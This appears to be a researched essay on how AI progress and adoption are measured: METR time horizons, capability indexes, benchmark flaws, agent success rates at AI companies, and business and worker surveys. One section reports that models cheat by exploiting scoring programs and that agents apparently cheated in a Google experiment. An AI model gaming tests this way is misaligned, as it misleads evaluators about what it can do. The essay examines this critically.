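| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row uses their old estimates in both columns. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and 89 days means about 17 times, so forecasts based on different rows will soon be far apart. Both sets of tasks show faster growth since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction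 of computing budgets.

Another weakness is the measurement of how long the tasks take people. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people it timed were a very small and biased sample. If METR overstated all the times by the same factor, the models would be less able than they appear but would be improving just as fast. If it overstated only the times for long tasks, it would have exaggerated the rate of improvement as well. For example, if the one-hour tasks really take an hour but the ten-hour tasks take five, an apparent gain of 3.3 doublings, from one hour to ten, is really only 2.3.

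### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026 METR published the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers publicly released models. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review account, reports that models' ability kept growing exponentially on tasks where software can check the answer, but was weaker on tasks that require judgement. For example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

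Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for this difference, because it is easiest to apply to problems with checkable answers. The new results are good evidence that the time horizon doesn't measure all intellectual work, but they are weak evidence on whether judgement is improving. The count of useful designs is still zero, which can't show whether this year's failures came closer to success than last year's. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

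METR has also tried a graded measure, the "expenditure horizon". An AI agent and a person each try to improve something, and METR compares how much improvement each achieves for the same amount of money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

The trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no improvement that held up when checked. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus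 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. That is modest compared with a time horizon of many hours, but the newer models again did better than the older ones.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Most benchmarks don't record how long their tasks take people, and they soon become too easy for the best models. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists some of the changes in leading scores during 2025. The leading score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it rose from about 75% to 85%. These percentages can't be sensibly averaged, and developers test different models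 on different benchmarks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses both problems with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score depends on the model's ability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number a for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

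A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose a is 1 for two tests. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which we can call 0. A middling model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts its ability at 2. It scores 12% on the hard test, which puts that test's difficulty at 4. A new model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. The index can now compare the old and new models, although they have no test in common, because the middling model took both tests.

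The method also corrects for the way percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. If Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA separated stronger systems from weaker ones equally well, the rise from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam would be a gain of 1.85 units of ability, and the rise from 75% to 85% on GPQA would be a gain of only 0.64.

In a chain of comparisons like this, an error in one link affects every comparison that depends on it. If the middling model had been trained on the easy test's questions, the index would overestimate its ability and that of every model compared through it. The index also doesn't measure anything the benchmarks leave out.

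Even so, the index agrees fairly well with the time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. In Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the index, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, and o3 22 points above it. GPT-4o's horizon is about 5 minutes, so the rule predicts 43 minutes for o1 and 106 for o3. The measured values are about 40 and 121. The rule was probably based partly on these models' results, so the match isn't independent proof, but it suggests that the horizon's growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks.

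The rule is pure extrapolation beyond the models METR has managed to measure. In a chart reproduced by Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's index to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

### Has progress accelerated?

Reasoning models accelerated progress in 2024 on most of Epoch AI's measures. The evidence for a further acceleration comes mainly from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that the index scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

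According to Infobae, METR added two reasons the figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research.

The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included. Outsiders can't test those, and even for public models METR's chart is incomplete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR measures some models long after release and skips others.

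Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks that much of this was catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before, so if the economists are right, other inputs must have mattered more. These objections all concern the rate of improvement.

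### Faulty tests, leaked answers and cheating

A benchmark can also be inaccurate because its tasks are flawed. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat. Confusing tasks make models look less capable than they are, while tasks that reward cheating make them look more capable. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Epoch AI reviewed widely used benchmarks in November and found severe problems in some of them.

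Poor work can also pass a test that functions as designed. SWE-bench gives a model a fault from a real software project and runs automatic tests on the model's repair. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of such projects rejected half of the passing repairs they reviewed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. On that basis, a model that scores 80% produces acceptable repairs only 40% of the time. Maintainers also reject repairs by people, so the fair correction is probably smaller. If the correction stays proportionally the same over time, it lowers the scores without changing their rate of growth. The scores could even understate growth, since a model that already passes nearly every test can still get better at writing code that maintainers will accept.

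Cheating has its largest effect at the top of the scale, where METR has few tasks. Suppose a model completes 40% of 16-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 40% by exploiting the scoring program. With the invented slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon is 10 hours if the exploits count as failures and 79 hours if they count as successes. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, so a horizon at this level means little unless the evaluators explain how they treated cheating.

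Long demonstrations outside benchmarks have the same problem. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues note that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run of Google's operating system experiment. Google added safeguards and ran the task again, but did not report how many attempts it needed or whether anyone restarted the agents by hand.

Training on the test is the most serious of these threats because it can make models seem to improve when they haven't. If the answers to a public benchmark spread across the web, each new model will have seen more of them, and scores will rise even if the models are no more capable. Developers have a motive to let this happen, or at least to train models on similar questions. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time horizons, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers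 sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real use.

Karnofsky replies that the rapid rise in scores is unlikely to be purely an artefact of measurement, because practical applications have also grown quickly (*AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, 2025). This evidence is weaker in this dispute than in others, since better packaging and more users can also increase the number of applications. Testing systems on new problems, such as those from each year's Olympiad, is a better safeguard against such artefacts.

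Marcus suggests instead that much of the recent advance comes from harnesses and other software around the models. METR partly tested this idea in its revision by running five models on the same tasks in two evaluation systems. GPT-4o's horizon was about a third lower in the new system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about a third higher. Effects of that size can't explain the difference between GPT-4o's horizon of 5 minutes and Opus 4.5's of 320 minutes. But neither system was designed to get the most out of a particular model, and a harness designed to do that can make a much larger difference, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

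The objection METR takes most seriously is that its tasks are too tidy. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few impose tight limits on resources, and few punish mistakes. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Better data about AI's performance in such conditions appeared only in the autumn of 2026.

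### Nine minutes at Google

Naam published the strongest version of this objection in November 2026. OpenAI had released figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths without help, and Google had released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates of these 80% horizons derived from the capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend.

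OpenAI's own summary allows a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | ×2.0 |
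| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | ×2.7 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | ×2.6 |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | ×1.3 |

The October figure in the last row matches Naam's 16 minutes, though the close agreement is partly luck, because he used more detailed data and adjusted it. The check also supports his claim about the rate, but much more strongly at the 80% bar than at 50%. At 80%, OpenAI's horizon would take about 19 months to double. At 50%, it doubled in about five months, slower than the 89 days METR's revised tasks show since 2024 but faster than the 196 days its full series shows since 2019. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because the curve has to be extended from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes.

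Growth at 80% may be slow partly because some requests fail whatever their length. If 15% are ambiguous, impossible or ruined by a broken tool, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the invented curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from 65 minutes to 13, while the 50% horizon falls only from 320 minutes to 212. If more than 20% of requests were bound to fail, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for bad requests and tool errors, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but the 80% horizon is very sensitive to this adjustment.

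The two kinds of horizon are also based on different human times. METR's tasks are new to the programmers it times, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might finish some of them up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who already know the work. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times, or at most about two doublings. Tenfold is the upper end of Naam's estimate, so the true gaps are probably larger than that. As Naam notes, *AI 2027* had also warned that horizons on benchmarks and on real work might differ a great deal.

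His argument against the level is therefore good. A benchmark horizon of 12 hours doesn't show that a model can take over a day and a half of someone's job. His argument about the rate is less secure because it depends mainly on the 80% bar and on a few months at one company. Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a rate.

Length is also a poor guide to which real tasks an agent can do, and a single time horizon averages over large differences between kinds of task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% on communication tasks and 43% on building research infrastructure.

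The same data are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress exists only on benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers set these tasks because they wanted the work done, so developers couldn't have trained on the answers in advance. Success on tasks of two to four hours still doubled in seven months. Some of the rise may come from more computing, better harnesses, or practice. The median researcher used 62% more agent computing in October than in September. OpenAI is also estimating the success of its own product. The mix of tasks may have changed, and if researchers gave their agents harder jobs as the agents improved, the figures understate the gain.

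## Measuring how far AI has spread and what it has changed

OpenAI's researchers can give an agent several hours of work, but few other people use AI that way. In the United States in November 2025, 12% of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work every day, while 78% worked for a firm that used AI in some form. Both numbers come from serious surveys, and people quote both kinds of figure as the rate of AI adoption.

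### A billion users

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison unfair because a social network is of little use until other people join, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. They add that Threads, which recruited its users from Instagram, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then became "something of a dud". After reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT grew more slowly, taking about another year to reach 200 million.

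By April 2026, ChatGPT had grown to over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, according to Goldman's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI's finance chief said the company's models reached more than 1 billion active users, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. The two figures can't be compared directly, because "active" can refer to a week or a month and the later figure covers all of OpenAI's models.

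Far fewer people use the most capable products, the agents that account for much of the recent progress. Goldman reports 4 million active users for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, or about one for every 225 people who used ChatGPT each week. Codex also has a smaller potential audience, because most people don't write software.

A national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 found that 39.4% had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Margondai and colleagues note that this is nearly double the rate for personal computers three years after their introduction. But a personal computer was a major purchase, while anyone with a phone could try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor think this easy access makes AI seem to be spreading faster than it is. People took up the internet over several years, as prices fell and they gained experience at work or at a friend's house.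 New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and mostly decide not to.

### From access to habit

The 39.4% figure comes from a survey that the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have run every quarter since August 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares it with a Census Bureau survey of businesses and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. All the figures are from November or December 2025.

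| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | 41% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 35% |
| Workers who used it for their job every day of that week | 12% |
| Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 18% |

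Even the executives didn't use AI much themselves. About 35% used it for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

Use of AI at work grew by 31% in a year, which is fast for any technology. Daily use grew by 32%, so the share of users who used it every day barely changed, from 29.4% in November 2024 (9.1 out of 31.0) to 29.5% in November 2025 (12.0 out of 40.7), even though the models improved a great deal over those twelve months. Individual users may still have come to use AI more, since newcomers who were only trying it out would have lowered that share.

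Surveys of daily use also give different figures. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey that found only 8% of workers used AI daily. A Business Standard column cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

### Three versions of one question

The Census Bureau has surveyed American businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023. The survey is the best record of how firms' use of AI has changed, but the Bureau has changed the question twice.

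The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it broadened this to "any of its business functions". In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was the new name for AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the last change to an executive order President Trump had signed a few weeks earlier.

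| Period | Wording | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Early November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Late September 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Late October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |

The first two figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the next two from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the last from IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

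The reported figure for AI use rose about 2.5-fold in the year to autumn 2026. It jumped 1.7-fold when the question changed, then rose 1.4-fold under the new question. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of the apparent growth came when the wording changed. Allen reports that the new question raised the figure by 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

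The old question had also given a misleading picture of large companies. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling by a couple of percentage points over the summer. When Willison redrew the chart in November 2026, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that reported using AI had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October, so the summer dip had been a poor guide to the following year.

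The "Super Intelligence" wording may have confused people. The share of firms that didn't know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has shown that the new name caused the change, and a single round of the survey is too little evidence to tell.

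The Census figure is far below the executives' 78% partly because it counts firms rather than workers. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56% of the American workforce but make up only 0.9% of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data from around the same time, found that weighting firms by employment raised the figure from 18% to 32%. Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the surveys, although Allen thinks this kind of difference probably explains much of the gap. Most of the remaining gap must come from the choice of firms, the wording, or the people who answered. Allen suggests businesses may tell the Census Bureau only about substantial use, while executives may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

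### Using AI and reorganising around it

Firms that use AI usually confine it to a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three functions or fewer.

A survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses comes closer to measuring whether firms have changed how they work. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had chosen to attend a business course, so they are probably keener on new tools than most. They also judged for themselves whether AI was "fully integrated", and may have meant something less than the redesign that factory owners eventually carried out around electric motors. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises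 sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 18% of the businesses using AI had agents, while 86% relied on standalone chatbots.

In Kent Applied's chart, the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, faster than among businesses in general. That is surprising if safety and regulation slow adoption, because hospitals and clinics should then be among the last to change. But what they use AI for matters, and the Census question doesn't distinguish between a clinic that uses it to type up notes and one that uses it to choose treatments. Most doctors in a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor said they used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictation. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion had risen by only one percentage point in a year.

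The number of people who have used AI is growing very quickly. The number of firms using it and the number of people using it daily are also growing quickly, but from a low base. The few figures on integration suggest much slower change, though no survey has tracked integration long enough to give a reliable rate. People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often looking at different stages of adoption.

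### What the companies' records add

AI companies can count how much their products are used, while surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that organisations buy for their staff. The amount of text it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that already had it in June 2025.

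If total use in June 2025 is set at 1, use by existing customers rose to about 4, and new customers added about 3. About half of the increase therefore came from wider adoption and half from heavier use by existing customers. Use is measured in tokens, however, so it also grows when answers get longer, and a fourfold rise doesn't mean that people completed four times as many tasks. The researchers all work for OpenAI or received payment from it, and their data cover only one company's product.

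Anthropic's records give a better idea of how people's habits changed. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations with Claude by how people worked with it. The share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little further discussion rose from 27% in late 2024 and early 2025 to 39% by August 2025. The share of tasks that involved writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that involved finding and fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

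Better models could explain this, since people have less reason to go back and forth if the first answer is right. People might also have learned to trust Claude with more, or different people might have started using it. Appel and colleagues ruled out a change in the mix of tasks, because the trend appeared across many occupations. They also checked whether the trend came from switching to a newer model to sort the conversations. When they sorted the new conversations with the older model, the trend was weaker but remained.

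Comparing countries casts some doubt on the idea that people delegate more to AI mainly because they have grown used to it. If that were the main cause, people in countries that use Claude heavily should delegate the most, but they delegate less than people in countries where Claude is rare, even after allowing for differences in the kinds of task. This makes improved models a somewhat more likely explanation than growing experience, but the evidence is weak because rich and poor countries differ in so many ways.

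New features had clearer effects. Searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% of use to 0.49% after Anthropic let Claude search the web in March 2025. A model can't look anything up without a search tool, so in practice the tool gave Claude a new ability. But the improvement was in the software around the model, and web search itself was decades old.

### The GPT-5 switch

In August 2025, OpenAI did something close to an experiment on distribution. Reasoning models had been available in ChatGPT for nearly a year, but people generally had to choose one from a menu of confusing names. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, fewer than 1% of users did so on any given day.

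OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that decides for itself when to answer quickly and when to think for longer. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave figures for daily use of reasoning models, which Willison (2025) quotes:

| | Before GPT-5 | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | under 1% | 7% |
| Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus | 7% | 24% |

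Even paying customers, who had the easiest access to the better models, mostly didn't use them. The switch let OpenAI give many more people longer reasoning without requiring them to learn anything.

A change like this can raise the success rate that users experience even if no model improves. Suppose a quick model gets 40% of hard questions right and a reasoning model gets 70%. If the share of hard questions that go to the reasoning model rises from 7% to 24%, the average success rate rises from 42% to 47%. This is only an illustration, because Altman's percentages are shares of users, not of questions. The success rate in the formula for completed tasks therefore reflects distribution as well as ability.

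The launch wasn't a clean test of the switch, because GPT-5 was also a new model and the publicity must have encouraged people to try it. The day after the launch, Altman said in an announcement, also quoted by Willison, that the switch had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to double the limits for Plus subscribers and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. Some of the rise may have come from these changes. But free users' habits rarely change sevenfold in three days unless the product changes, and a better model alone would not have made people open the menu.

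Four months later, on 11 December, OpenAI partly reversed the experiment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that it stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and made the quick GPT-5.2 Instant their default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said automatic switching had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Sending more questions to those models was also expensive.

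Some people preferred a quick answer to a better one, and OpenAI had to pay for the improvement every time somebody used it. Many people's default model got worse in December, though OpenAI's most capable models didn't. Dating the arrival of reasoning models by when free users began using them would put it in August 2025, eleven months late.

### Looking for effects

Randomised trials are the most direct way to find out whether AI helps people work. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%.

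The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on developers who needed little help with their own code. METR tried again with later tools. Its new estimates pointed towards a time saving, but it could not rule out a small loss. Because AI use had spread, many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so METR considered the results unreliable.

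The programmers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which people say AI saves them time. Among the small businesses using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% reported a positive effect and 74% named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. Allen notes that *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between the expectations of managers and workers. Senior leaders expected AI to raise productivity more, and reduce employment more, than workers did, so at least one group must be wrong.

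Financial results are harder to misremember, but their causes are difficult to identify. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% of small businesses said AI had helped them financially and 27% reported no effect so far. Revenue grew in 2025 at 68% of the businesses that used AI frequently, compared with 37% of those that used it rarely or never. AI may have helped them grow, but as PYMNTS acknowledges, a growing business also has more money and more reason to buy new tools. The same problem arises with larger companies. Chatterji and colleagues found that public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were bigger and more valuable and spent more on research than those without it, so they would probably have outperformed the others anyway.

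So far, firms report very little effect on jobs. Over the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said it had made no difference, 2.3% that it had increased employment and 2.0% that it had reduced it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change.

Asking firms whether AI has changed their number of employees could miss some real effects. A firm that decides not to hire someone still has the same number of employees, so it can truthfully report no change. In the PYMNTS survey, 26% of businesses said AI had led them to skip a hire, end a contract, cut hours or lay someone off, and they were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire as to have laid someone off. Six in ten AI users also said they produced more with the same staff, a gain that,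 if real, wouldn't show up in a count of employees.

### Why weak effects don't show weak capability

Some people infer from the small effects on profits and jobs that AI can't do much. The slow electrification of factories is one reason to doubt this, and a simple calculation gives another. Suppose the 41% of workers who use AI at work give it jobs that used to take them two hours of a 40-hour week. Even if AI did those jobs instantly and perfectly, it would free only

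41% × (2 / 40) ≈ 2%

of all working hours. A much worse system that halved the time for the same jobs would free 1%. National statistics would have trouble telling either from ordinary changes in the economy, so they can say very little about which system people have.

A firm can also lose the time it saves. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but the client still takes three weeks to approve it, the deal closes only slightly sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition can have a similar effect. When both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents, each does more work and neither is better off. In their data on businesses that build Claude into their own software, Appel and colleagues found that complex uses depended on giving the model the right background information, which some firms could provide only after spending heavily on reorganising their records.

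Weak effects are evidence of weak capability when researchers know how much people used the system and for what. In METR's first trial, for example, programmers had AI for about half of their tasks and finished those more slowly than the ones without it, so low adoption couldn't explain the result. This counts against early-2025 tools for expert work on familiar code, but it doesn't apply to the models of late 2026.

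### Why rapid uptake doesn't show new capability

Companies draw the opposite inference just as often in their announcements, and it fails for similar reasons. Threads grew quickly because Instagram already had a large number of users. Reasoning models reached seven times as many free users in August 2025 mainly because OpenAI began giving them to its large existing audience without requiring people to choose them.

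New capability can also go almost unused, so uptake is a poor measure of ability. Reasoning models brought one of the largest improvements on record in mathematics and programming, but for nearly a year hardly anyone on ChatGPT used them on a typical day.

People do seem to respond to better models, though, particularly at work. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks businesses gave Claude most often tended to be the more expensive ones, which suggests that businesses cared more about the model's capabilities than its price. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, examines this response more directly. Between April and November, business users' requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold, while their requests to all models grew 1.4-fold, so the large models' share grew about 2.5-fold.

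OpenAI then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. It used GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, to estimate how much better GPT-5.6 was than GPT-5.5 at each department's work. The more the model had improved at a department's work, the more that department tended to shift its requests to large models. This is a better test than a count of users, because a publicity campaign or a price cut should affect every department similarly.

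But the correlation was weak, at 0.34, so differences in improvement account for about 12% (0.34²) of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. OpenAI also built the benchmark, sells the models and holds the usage data. The study is most useful as a first attempt at the right comparison.

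### Data that would connect models to use

AI companies could answer the question much more convincingly by releasing a new model to randomly chosen customers first. OpenAI didn't give everyone GPT-5 at once, but Altman described the delay as a rollout difficulty, not an experiment. If OpenAI had chosen the first users at random, it could have compared them with people who were still waiting.

The launch of GPT-5 also shows why such a trial would need more than two groups, since it changed both the model and the menu for choosing one. One group would keep the old models and the old menu, a second would get the new model with the old menu, a third would get the old models with an automatic switch, and a fourth would get both changes. Prices, usage limits and advertising would have to be the same for all four. OpenAI could then see how much of any rise in use came from the better model and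 how much from the easier product.

The company would have to follow the same people for months, because curiosity about a new model soon fades. It would also need to record which model answered each request. A count of ChatGPT's weekly users can't show whether someone used a reasoning model for an hour or an instant model for ten seconds.

Measuring the effect on work would require information that AI companies usually don't have. Chatterji and colleagues obtained some of it by linking ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial records of 417 public companies. But a company's annual revenue depends on too many other things to isolate the effect of one model. Researchers would learn more from the work itself, such as whether a client accepted a report, whether a software fix was still in use three months later, and how long colleagues spent on corrections.
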